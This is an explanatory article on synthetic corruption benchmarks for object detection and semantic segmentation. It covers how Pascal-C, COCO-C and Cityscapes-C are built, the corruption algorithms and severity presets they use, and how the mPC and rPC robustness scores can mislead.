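# Synthetic corruption benchmarks for 2D object detection and semantic segmentation

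## What the benchmarks measure and where they came from

Synthetic corruption benchmarks test how well computer-vision models work on degraded images. The images come from the test set of an existing dataset and are altered by algorithms that imitate sensor noise, blur, bad weather or the side effects of digital processing. Each algorithm is called a corruption, and its strength is set by a severity level from 1 to 5. The labels stay the same because the corruptions don't change what the objects are or where they appear. A model trained on clean images is then tested on the corrupted copies to measure how far its score drops.

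Photographs of blizzards or dirty lenses are hard to collect and slow to label, while an algorithm can add snow to any number of already labelled images. However, artificial snow may not affect a model in the way real snow does. For models that locate things in an image, the best-known synthetic corruption benchmarks are Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, which date from 2019.

### Detection and segmentation

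Suppose a camera behind a windshield records a street with a pedestrian and two parked cars, one partly hiding the other, under a strip of sky. An image classification model only has to report that the image contains a car. An object detector has to locate each object, so it returns a rectangle, or bounding box, around the pedestrian and each of the two cars, with a class and a confidence value for every box. Instance segmentation also produces a mask of the exact pixels that belong to each object, keeping the two cars separate. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, including road and sky, but does not separate objects of the same class, so the two overlapping cars merge into one region labeled "car".

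In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) distinguish "things", such as people and chairs, which are easy to label one by one, from "stuff", such as sky, street and grass, which has no clear boundaries. Detection and instance segmentation deal with things, so road and sky do not appear in the detector's output. Semantic segmentation can cover both things and stuff.

### How a prediction earns its score

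The scores for all of these tasks are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around the nearer car is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels. Together the boxes cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200 pixels, so the IoU is 4,800 / 7,200, or about 0.67.

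A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold. PASCAL VOC, a yearly recognition contest that began in 2005, set the threshold at 0.5. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2009) explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that they deliberately set it low because hand-drawn boxes are inexact, for instance around a person with arms and legs spread. The shifted box in the example passes, but it would fail if it were shifted by more than a third of its width.

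Average precision (AP) turns many such verdicts into one number per class. Sorting a detector's boxes by confidence gives a ranked list. At any point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects that the detector has found so far. The 2007 contest averaged precision over eleven recall levels:

$$AP = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} \max_{\tilde{r} \geq r} p(\tilde{r})$$

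Here $p(\tilde{r})$ is the precision at recall $\tilde{r}$, and taking the maximum smooths out small wiggles in the curve. Suppose a test set holds four cars and a detector returns five boxes, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.75 at a recall of 0.75. The detector never finds the fourth car, so the three highest recall levels contribute nothing, and AP is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75) / 11, or about 0.68. Repeated boxes also lower the score. Under the rules in Everingham and Winn (2007), *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, five boxes on one object count as one correct detection and four false ones.

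AP at the single threshold of 50% is called AP50. The COCO dataset introduced a stricter version, usually written AP, which averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The shifted box counts as correct at the four lowest thresholds and wrong at the other six. The choice of score matters for damaged images because a detector that still finds every car in a blurred picture, but draws its boxes less precisely, could keep its AP50 and lose much of its AP. Both scores are usually means over all classes, which many papers write as mAP.

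For semantic segmentation the regions are sets of pixels, and the formula becomes

$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to a class, FP those that it wrongly gives to the class, and FN those that it misses. The mean over classes is the mIoU, the standard segmentation score. PASCAL VOC first used a simpler measure, the share of a class's pixels that the model labels correctly. Everingham and colleagues replaced it in 2008 because a model that labels the whole image "car" would get a perfect score for cars. IoU has a bias of its own. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, point out that it favours objects that fill a large part of the image, because it pools pixels over the whole test set. A model can therefore lose many distant pedestrians at little cost to its mIoU,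 provided it gets the near ones right.

### ImageNet-C and its central rule

All the later benchmarks are modelled on ImageNet-C, which tests image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions, each at five severity levels, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This gives 75 corrupted versions of the set. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Earlier studies had mostly chosen their own few distortions, such as Gaussian noise or one kind of blur. A fixed and varied list was meant to stop researchers from changing the test or picking the results that suited them. Speech recognition researchers had similarly used shared test sets of noisy audio for years.

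The central rule is that a network should not be trained on the test corruptions. Researchers may use the ImageNet training images, any additional training data, standard augmentations such as cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. Anyone who trains on the test corruptions should say so. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen, as people handle unfamiliar photo filters, and a model trained on the test's snow corruption would look more robust than it is. Other groups found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types, which supports this concern. The benchmark supplies four separate corruptions for tuning a method before the final test, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

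"Unseen" means only that the model was not trained on the benchmark's own corruption algorithms. It may still have been trained on similarly degraded images. Uniform noise looks rather like the Gaussian noise in the test, and a large outside training set may well contain real fog, blur and compression damage.

### Corruptions versus adversarial perturbations

Much research on robustness concerns a different threat, the adversarial perturbation: a small change to an image that somebody computes in order to make a particular model fail. Often a person cannot see it. A corruption is usually visible, and its algorithm knows nothing about the model under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a set of corruptions $C$, corruption robustness is an average:

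$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

This is the chance of a correct answer on images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, averaged over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(x + \delta) = y\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels that must stay below a small limit $b$, and the formula selects the most harmful such change. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), already contrasted common corruptions with worst-case changes.

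A good score on a corruption benchmark is thus no evidence that a model is safe against an attacker, and it is only a rough guide to how often the model will fail in use. The first formula weights each corruption by its approximate real-world frequency, but the benchmark's summary score weights all 15 equally, even though most cameras are used in poor light more often than behind frosted glass.

### From classification to detection

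Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues at the University of Tübingen extended the scheme to detection in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), with self-driving cars in mind. They argue that data for unusual weather are hard to get and that nobody can foresee every condition a car will meet, so it is practical to test a model on a wide range of corruptions it has not trained on. They kept the 15 corruptions, the ban on training with them, the five severity levels and the four extra corruptions for validation. They left out adversarial examples, which they considered a more extreme but much rarer problem than blur, noise or snow.

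The Robust Detection Benchmark consists of Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues chose PASCAL VOC and COCO as source datasets because they were the most common ones for general detection, and Cityscapes because it was the most common for street scenes. They also ran instance segmentation models on COCO-C and Cityscapes-C.

Pascal-C uses the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. These are photographs from Flickr, with boxes around objects of 20 classes, including people, cats, buses and sofas. Pascal-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each image, 371,400 in total. The VOC organisers marked some objects as "difficult", for reasons that included small size, poor lighting and motion blur, and excluded them from scoring. Some of the hardest objects to see are therefore missing even from the score on clean images.

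COCO-C uses the 2017 validation set of COCO, about 5,000 images. Lin and colleagues reported 328,000 images, 2.5 million labelled objects and 91 object types for the full dataset, but *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists 80 categories in the version used today. The collectors searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid neatly framed images of single objects, so the images average 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC.

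Cityscapes consists of street scenes recorded by a car-mounted camera in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Of its 5,000 finely labelled images, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The organisers withhold the test labels, so outside researchers normally corrupt the 500 validation images, which they can score themselves. Semantic segmentation is scored on 19 classes, but detectors only have to find people and vehicles, the only classes with labels for individual objects. Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow, which they thought required specialised methods and datasets. This makes the images a clean starting point for adding artificial weather, but a model trained only on Cityscapes gets no real examples of those conditions.

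### From classification to semantic segmentation

Kamann and Rother (2019), at Heidelberg University, did the corresponding work for semantic segmentation in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. They defined robustness by the same procedure, training on clean data and validating on corrupted data, and excluded adversarial attacks as typically unrealistic. They corrupted the validation sets of Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC 2012 (1,449 images) and ADE20K (2,000 images). ADE20K is a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes. In total, they generated almost 400,000 images.

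Michaelis and colleagues adapted the ImageNet-C algorithms to images of any size and otherwise kept the list of corruptions. Kamann and Rother found the algorithms insufficiently realistic and added three corruptions modelled on how real cameras and lenses behave, for a total of 19. The other 16 are 12 of the 15 corruptions on ImageNet-C's main list and the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for validation. A researcher can therefore tune a model on speckle noise, one of those four, without breaking the rules of ImageNet-C or Michaelis and colleagues' benchmark, but the model will then have been tuned on part of Kamann and Rother's test.

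### Two tests called Cityscapes-C

The Tübingen group gave the name Cityscapes-C to a detection test. The Heidelberg paper and a later segmentation study, *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020), refer only to corrupted variants of the Cityscapes dataset. *SegFormer* (2021), which introduced a transformer network for segmentation, uses the name Cityscapes-C for a segmentation test. It follows the Heidelberg procedure with the 16 corruptions from ImageNet-C and takes its comparison figures from Kamann and Rother.

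| Test set | Task | Clean source images | Corruptions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | Detection | VOC2007 test (4,952) | 15 | AP50 |
| COCO-C | Detection, instance segmentation | COCO 2017 validation (about 5,000) | 15 | AP |
| Cityscapes-C (detection) | Detection, instance segmentation | Cityscapes validation (500) | 15 | AP |
| Cityscapes-C (segmentation) | Semantic segmentation | Cityscapes validation (500) | 16 or 19 | mIoU |

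"Cityscapes-C" can refer to either an object detection benchmark or a semantic segmentation benchmark, which are easy to confuse because both corrupt the same 500 photographs. The detection benchmark reports AP for boxes around people and vehicles, while the segmentation benchmark reports mIoU over 19 pixel classes. They also share only 12 corruptions, so a "Cityscapes-C" score can't be interpreted without knowing the task.

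## How the corrupted images are made

Michaelis and colleagues published their corruption functions as a free Python library called imagecorruptions. According to its PyPI page, users can corrupt an image with a single call, passing in the image, the name of a corruption and a level from 1 to 5. Looping over the 15 corruption names and five levels produces the whole benchmark.

Each corruption has five presets in its own units, and the severity level only selects one of them. The corruption functions come from the ImageNet-C code. YAMLE, a machine-learning toolkit, contains an adapted copy with separate presets for images up to 32 pixels, 64-pixel images and larger images. Detection and segmentation images are all in the largest group. Other copies can differ in detail.

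### Making the code accept any image

The original functions are designed for small, square colour images. A packaged version on PyPI, *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, takes images of exactly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. This suits classification, where researchers usually crop every image to the same square, but PASCAL VOC and COCO contain photographs of many shapes, and Cityscapes frames measure 2048 by 1024 pixels.

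Michaelis and colleagues adapted the functions to images of any size and added support for greyscale images, which make up about 2–3% of PASCAL VOC and COCO. The frost corruption overlays a piece cut from a photograph of ice crystals, so the library enlarges the photograph if it is smaller than the image.

Motion blur and snow both relied on ImageMagick, a separate image-editing program that the standard Python package managers could not install. For convenience, Michaelis and colleagues removed this dependency by rewriting the motion blur in Python, but the new blur may not match the old one pixel for pixel.

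### Noise

In the formulas below, $x$ is the value of one colour channel at one pixel, from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. It adds a random number to every value:

$$x' = x + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ rises from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.38 at level 5, where the typical error is more than a third of the range from black to white.

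Shot noise comes from the fact that light arrives in separate photons, so a sensor counts slightly different numbers from one moment to the next. The function draws a random count from a Poisson distribution and rescales it:

$$x' = \frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the average count at full brightness. It falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5, so at level 5 each channel can only take the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The variance of the result is $x/c$, so bright areas get more noise than dark ones and a black pixel stays black.

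Impulse noise imitates bit errors by replacing randomly chosen values with 0 or 1. It replaces 3% of values at level 1 and 27% at level 5. Because the function treats the three colour channels separately, the specks are coloured, and the share of affected pixels is larger than the share of replaced values. At level 5, the chance that all three channels of a pixel are left unchanged is 0.73³, or 39%, so about 61% of pixels are affected.

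### Blur

Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens by replacing each pixel with the average over a disk around it. The disk's radius is 3 pixels at level 1 and 10 at level 5. Motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera by averaging along a short line at a random angle. The line is 21 pixels long at level 1 and 41 at level 5, and pixels near its middle get the most weight.

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene. The function enlarges the image in small steps, up to about 10% at level 1 and 30% at level 5, crops each copy to the original size and averages the copies. The centre stays fairly sharp, while the edges blur into streaks that point outwards.

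Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. It first blurs the image slightly, then swaps pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and blurs again, which makes outlines ragged as well as soft. At level 5, a swap can reach up to 4 pixels in each direction, and the function goes over the image twice.

### Weather

Snow is the most elaborate of the 15 corruptions. The function generates random noise, enlarges it, removes everything below a threshold to leave scattered flakes, and blurs the flakes into streaks. It also mixes the photograph with a brighter grey version of itself, which lightens it and reduces its contrast. A mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.65 at level 1 and 0.84 at level 5 before the flakes are added. Finally, the function adds the flakes twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees. A model may therefore fail on the resulting image as much because of the lost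 contrast as because of the flakes.

Frost is a weighted sum of the image and a random piece of a frost photograph. At level 1, the weights are 1 for the image and 0.4 for the frost; at level 5, they are 0.6 and 0.75. The code lists six frost photographs but randomly picks from only the first five.

Fog adds a random cloud pattern and then rescales the result:

$$x' = (x + cF)\,\frac{m}{m + c}$$

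$F$ is the fog pattern, with values from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the highest value in the clean image. The diamond-square algorithm generates the pattern by filling in a grid from coarse to fine, averaging neighbouring points and adding random offsets. The strength $c$ grows from 1.5 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. If $m$ is 1, the scene keeps 40% of its own contrast at level 1 and 25% at level 5. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but this pattern ignores distance, so a dense patch can cover the nearest car and leave the building behind it clear. Later depth-based corruptions address this fault.

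The brightness corruption, which represents changing daylight, raises the brightness of every pixel by between 0.1 and 0.5 while keeping its hue. It never darkens the image, and none of the other 14 corruptions is designed to, so the benchmark has no real equivalent of night. Gaussian noise adds the grain of a night photograph, but to an otherwise daylit scene.

### Digital corruptions

The contrast corruption pulls every value towards the average $\mu$ of its colour channel:

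$$x' = \mu + c\,(x - \mu)$$

The factor $c$ drops from 0.4 to 0.05 at level 5. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness steps per channel, and at level 5 the whole scene spans only about 13 of them.

Pixelate shrinks the image to between 60% and 25% of its width and height, then enlarges it again without smoothing. At level 5 this produces blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. The JPEG corruption saves the image at a low quality setting, from 25 down to 7, which leaves visible blocks and false edges.

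Elastic transform distorts the geometry of the image. First it moves three anchor points by random amounts, which shifts, stretches and tilts the whole image. Then it pushes small regions in random directions, smoothing these movements so that neighbouring regions move together. Oddly, the anchor points in YAMLE's copy can move by up to 10% of the image size at level 1 and 20% at level 2, but only 2% at levels 3 to 5, where the local movements cause more of the distortion.

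The main setting of each function in YAMLE is as follows. Several functions have further settings that also change with the level.

| Family | Corruption | Main setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Noise | Shot | Count at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Noise | Impulse | Values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
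| Blur | Defocus | Disk radius (pixels) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Blur | Glass | Longest swap (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Blur | Motion | Line length (pixels) | 21 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 41 |
| Blur | Zoom | Largest enlargement (approx.) | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Weather | Snow | Weight of bleached copy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Weather | Frost | Weight of frost photograph | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
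| Weather | Fog | Strength *c* | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Weather | Brightness | Amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Contrast kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Digital | Elastic transform | Largest anchor shift (share of image size) | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Digital | Pixelate | Reduced size | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Digital | JPEG | Quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

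Most of the corruption functions are random, so each image gets its own fog pattern, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich included this variation deliberately because real corruptions also vary at a given strength. Two researchers who generate COCO-C separately will therefore test on slightly different images unless they use the same random seed. This probably has little effect on a score averaged over thousands of images. Even on the much smaller Cityscapes set, Kamann and Rother report a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points of mIoU for their noise results.

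### The four validation corruptions

Speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate are the corruptions set aside for tuning a method. Speckle noise multiplies the random number by the pixel value before adding it, so it is strongest in bright areas:

$$x' = x + x\,n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Its $\sigma$ runs from 0.15 to 0.6. Gaussian blur averages over a soft-edged neighbourhood whose standard deviation grows from 1 to 6 pixels.

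Spatter imitates a dirty lens. It covers parts of the image with pale turquoise drops of water at levels 1 to 3 and with brown mud at levels 4 and 5. Saturate cuts the colour saturation to 30% and 10% at levels 1 and 2, which leaves the picture nearly grey. At levels 3 to 5 it multiplies the saturation by 2, 5 and 20, which makes the colours garish. For each of these corruptions, a curve of performance against severity level therefore covers two different kinds of damage.

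The PyPI page recommends that anyone who trains on the 15 test corruptions despite the ban use the four validation corruptions as the test instead. The resulting score is for a different and much smaller benchmark.

### Fixed pixel sizes on a large street image

The disk radius, line length and swap distance are set in pixels and stay the same for all images larger than 64 pixels. For images of 64 pixels or less, YAMLE uses smaller presets. Defocus blur at level 5 has a radius of 1.5 pixels on a 32-pixel image and 3 pixels on a 64-pixel image, about 4.7% of the width in both cases. On larger images the radius is 10 pixels, which is 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet image but 0.5% of the width of a 2048-pixel Cityscapes frame. Keeping the ImageNet proportion on Cityscapes would take a radius of about 91 pixels.

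The strongest defocus blur is optically rather mild on Cityscapes, because its width in pixels is fixed. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a patch of fixed physical size, which covers more pixels on a sensor of the same size with higher resolution. Snow streaks are also mild, since the function smears them over at most 25 pixels. Level 5 pixelation still leaves a street scene of 512 by 256 pixels, with more detail than an uncorrupted 224-pixel ImageNet image. Zoom blur and elastic transform scale with the image because their settings are proportions.

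Blur can obscure small objects in Cityscapes images. A blur disk with a radius of 10 pixels is about 21 pixels across, so it barely softens a nearby car that is 400 pixels wide but blends a distant pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide into the background.

Resizing also changes the blur that reaches the network. Michaelis and colleagues enlarged COCO images until the shorter side measured 800 pixels, which stretches a 10-pixel blur radius to about 17 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph. They kept Cityscapes images at their original size, with a shorter side of 1024 pixels, so the radius stayed at 10. The same corruption at the same level is therefore a different test on each dataset, and it changes again if another group resizes the images differently.

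### How many images the benchmarks contain

Each source image has 75 corrupted copies, so COCO-C contains 5,000 × 75 = 375,000 images, about as many as Pascal-C, and Cityscapes-C (detection) contains 500 × 75 = 37,500. A complete COCO-C test also includes the 5,000 clean images for comparison, so the detector has to process 380,000 images. Some studies reduce this work by using fewer corruptions or severity levels, which is one reason to be careful with published results.

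All 37,500 Cityscapes-C images show the same 500 street scenes, with the same cars and pedestrians in the same places, so the test has little variety of content for its size. If a class is rare in the originals, corrupting each of its few examples 75 times does little to make its score more reliable.

### Kamann and Rother's camera faults

The first of the three corruptions that Kamann and Rother added for realism is a new kind of noise. Gaussian noise treats dark and bright areas alike, and shot noise is stronger in bright ones. In photographs from real cameras, where noise from several physical sources adds up, dark pixels are noisier than bright ones. Their intensity-dependent noise reproduces this:

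$$I_c = \log_2\!\left(2^{\Phi_c} + w_s\,(N_{lum} + N_{chrom,c})\right)$$

$\Phi_c$ is the clean value of colour channel $c$, and the weight $w_s$ sets the noise strength at severity level $s$. Both $N$ terms are drawn from a normal distribution. The luminance term $N_{lum}$ is the same for all three channels of a pixel and produces grey grain, while the chrominance term $N_{chrom,c}$ differs between channels and produces coloured grain.

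The logarithm makes the noise depend on brightness. For small amounts of noise, the change in the pixel is roughly

$$\frac{w_s\,(N_{lum} + N_{chrom,c})}{2^{\Phi_c}\,\ln 2}$$

The factor $2^{\Phi_c}$ in the denominator is 1 for a black pixel and 2 for a white one, so black pixels get about twice as much noise as white ones. The realistic noise is also weaker overall than the older kinds. On Cityscapes, even at level 3 it has a better signal-to-noise ratio than Gaussian noise at level 1. If a model performs better on the realistic noise, the reason may be that the noise is weaker.

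Their second addition, PSF blur, imitates the imperfections of a lens. A point spread function (PSF) describes how a lens smears a single point of light. In real lenses the smear is usually small in the middle of the image and larger towards the edges, whereas defocus and Gaussian blur are equally strong everywhere. Kamann and Rother computed three PSFs with the optical design program Zemax and applied them to Cityscapes. In their example PSF, most of the light stays near the centre, so the blur is mild.

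The third is geometric distortion, in which the lens bends straight lines. Barrel distortion makes them bulge outwards. Software can correct this if it knows the properties of the lens, but those change over time and with the surroundings, and the correction itself can degrade the image. Kamann and Rother argue that it can be better to use the distorted image directly, so it makes sense to test models on distorted images. They applied several strengths of barrel distortion, using a fourth-degree polynomial of the distance from the image centre.

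The Heidelberg study omits three of the main ImageNet-C corruptions, namely zoom blur, pixelate and elastic transform. It also counts brightness as a digital corruption, while ImageNet-C counts it as weather. Brightness is a fairly mild corruption, so this change makes the digital average look better and the weather average look worse. The study's weather average covers snow, spatter, fog and frost, and is not comparable with a weather average from Michaelis and colleagues, even apart from differences in task and dataset.

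### When objects move but their labels do not

The benchmarks assume that a corruption leaves the labels valid. In classification, this holds for all 15 corruptions. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after an elastic transform. But the same transform can make a detection label wrong, because the label includes the object's position and the transform changes positions.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that the benchmark warps the image but not its annotations. The measured loss therefore comes partly from worse detection and partly from the mismatch between the moved objects and their old boxes, which would lower the score of even a detector that located every object perfectly in the warped image.

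Whether a correct prediction is scored as wrong depends on the size of the object. Suppose the elastic transform moves an object 10 pixels sideways, the farthest an anchor point can move at levels 3 to 5 in a 500-pixel image. If the object is 200 pixels wide, a perfect prediction overlaps the original box with an IoU of 190 / 210, or 0.90, which lowers the score only slightly. If it is 20 pixels wide, the IoU is 10 / 30, or 0.33. The prediction then fails even the lenient 50% threshold and counts as a false detection, and the object counts as missed. AP falls more than AP50 because it also includes stricter thresholds.

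With the presets in YAMLE, the mismatch is worst at the two lowest levels. At level 2, an anchor point in the same image can move by 100 pixels. The objects remain easy to recognise because the transform mostly shifts and tilts the whole scene, but many end up far from their boxes. Becker and colleagues measured the difference between clean and warped COCO images in three ways, and all three showed larger differences at levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. The order could differ in a copy of the code with other presets.

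Elastic transform is one of 15 equally weighted corruptions, so the mismatch can distort only a fifteenth of the average score. It matters more when the results for each corruption are read separately, because a low score for elastic transform is weak evidence that a detector handles bent shapes poorly.

Zoom blur has a milder form of the same problem. At level 5 the function averages 12 layers, and only two of them show the scene at its original size. For a car 500 pixels from the centre of a Cityscapes frame, the other copies extend up to 150 pixels outwards. The annotated box still marks the car's position in the clean image, at the inner end of the smear, so a predicted box around the whole smear may not match it.

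Kamann and Rother avoided this mismatch by applying their barrel distortion to the label maps as well as the images, and by leaving out elastic transform and zoom blur. When distorting the labels, they had to use the nearest original pixel instead of blending neighbours, because a label map stores classes as numbers. In the usual Cityscapes numbering, a person is 11 and a car is 13, so blending pixels at the border between them could produce 12, which means "rider".

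According to the documentation of imgaug, an image library that wraps the imagecorruptions functions, the brightness function changes only the image. That is enough for brightness, which doesn't move objects. Elastic transforms do move them, and the version in Albumentations, another image library, can warp masks and bounding boxes along with the image. Scoring the same predictions against both the original and the warped boxes would show how much of the drop in score comes from mismatched labels. But if the benchmark switched to warped labels, new elastic-transform scores could not be compared with those published since 2019.

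## How the loss of performance is scored

A full test on COCO-C produces 76 AP scores, one for the clean images and one for each of the 75 corrupted copies. Michaelis and colleagues condense them into three numbers. The first is clean performance (P), the score on the undamaged images. The second is mean performance under corruption (mPC), the average of the 75 corrupted scores:

$$mPC = \frac{1}{75} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}$$

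Here $P_{c,s}$ is the score on corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. The third is relative performance under corruption (rPC), the share of the clean score that is left:

$$rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{clean}}$$

The usual baseline is Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each of them. The backbone, a convolutional network with 50 layers, turns the image into features. On COCO this detector has a clean AP of 36.3 and an mPC of 18.2, so its rPC is 18.2 / 36.3, or 50.1%. The published value is 50.2%, presumably because it comes from unrounded scores.

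The benchmark scores each of the 75 copies separately, then averages the scores. Pooling all 375,000 images into one test would give a different result, because AP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, and boxes from lightly and heavily corrupted images would be ranked together.

An average such as mPC also hides how performance falls as severity increases. A detector that scored 30, 25, 18, 12 and 6 at the five severity levels of fog would have a mean of 18.2, and so would one that scored 18.2 at every level. The first is much better in light fog but nearly useless in heavy fog. A plot of score against severity shows the difference.

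### Why the benchmark ranks by mPC

Submissions to the Robust Detection Benchmark must report P, mPC and rPC, and are ranked by mPC. mPC measures detection quality on corrupted images, which is what matters to anyone who has to use the detector in bad conditions. The other two numbers help explain a detector's mPC, which equals P multiplied by rPC. A detector can raise its mPC by being better in general or by losing a smaller share of its score on corrupted images.

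rPC would make a poor ranking by itself, because a detector that is bad at everything has little to lose. One with an AP of 2 on clean and corrupted images alike would get a perfect rPC of 100%. Among good detectors, rPC favours those with a high clean score. A detector that drops from 36 to 18 keeps 50%, while one that drops by the same 18 points from 50 keeps 64%. Whether the second is "more robust" depends on whether one thinks of damage as costing a fixed number of points or a fixed share.

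### A higher rPC with worse detections

An experiment by Michaelis and colleagues shows that the problem with rPC can arise in practice. They used style transfer to give the training images the colours and textures of randomly chosen paintings while keeping their content. Earlier work on classification had found that networks rely heavily on texture, which many corruptions destroy. If a cat has the texture of an oil painting in one training image and of a watercolour in another, the network has to rely more on the cat's shape.

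The same Faster R-CNN was trained in three ways: on the ordinary images, on the stylised images, and on both. None of the training sets contained the benchmark's corruptions.

| Benchmark | Training images | P | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C (AP50) | Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| | Stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| | Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO-C (AP) | Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
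| | Stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| | Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes-C (detection, AP) | Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| | Stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| | Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on stylised images alone gives the best rPC on all three benchmarks, but training on both stylised and original images gives the best mPC on all three. The conflict is most serious on COCO-C, where training on stylised images alone raises rPC from 50.2% to 65.6% while mPC falls from 18.2 to 14.1. The detector gets worse on both corrupted and clean images, and its rPC rises only because its clean score falls more steeply.

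Stylised training raises both rPC and mPC on Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C. Because mPC = P × rPC, mPC rises when the increase in rPC outweighs the loss in clean score P. On PASCAL VOC the detector loses 16% of its clean score and rPC rises by 22%, so mPC rises slightly. On Cityscapes it loses 22% and rPC rises by 54%, so mPC rises more. On COCO it loses 41% and rPC rises by only 31%, so mPC falls.

The pattern is the same for instance segmentation. With Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outputs masks, stylised training lowered mPC on COCO-C from 16.9 to 13.2 and raised it on Cityscapes-C from 10.0 to 11.3. It also raised rPC by more than 14 percentage points on both benchmarks.

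The same problem appears to a smaller degree when only the backbone's pre-training uses stylised images. In another comparison on COCO-C, replacing ordinary ImageNet images with stylised ones at that stage raised rPC from 48.7% to 51.3% but lowered mPC from 15.5 to 15.3. Reporting only rPC could make this look like an improvement.

### The same ratio for segmentation

Segmentation papers also use rPC, with mIoU in place of AP, but sometimes under another name. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert et al., 2025) defines a "Robustness Score" as the mean mIoU over all corruptions and strengths, divided by the mIoU on the original images. A "retention rate" is also rPC if it means mIoU on corrupted images divided by mIoU on clean images.

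Their experiment resembles the one on detection. They divided Cityscapes training images into random patches, repainted each patch in a different style and trained DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation network, on the result. With 16 patches per image, the Robustness Score rose from 27.08% to 53.91%, an increase of 99%, while clean mIoU fell from 74.40 to 63.44. Multiplying the Robustness Score by clean mIoU gives the mean mIoU on corrupted images, which rose from about 20.1 to 34.2. Unlike the stylised detector on COCO-C, the network therefore improved on corrupted images, but by about 70% rather than 99%. The rest of the increase in the Robustness Score comes from the lower clean mIoU.

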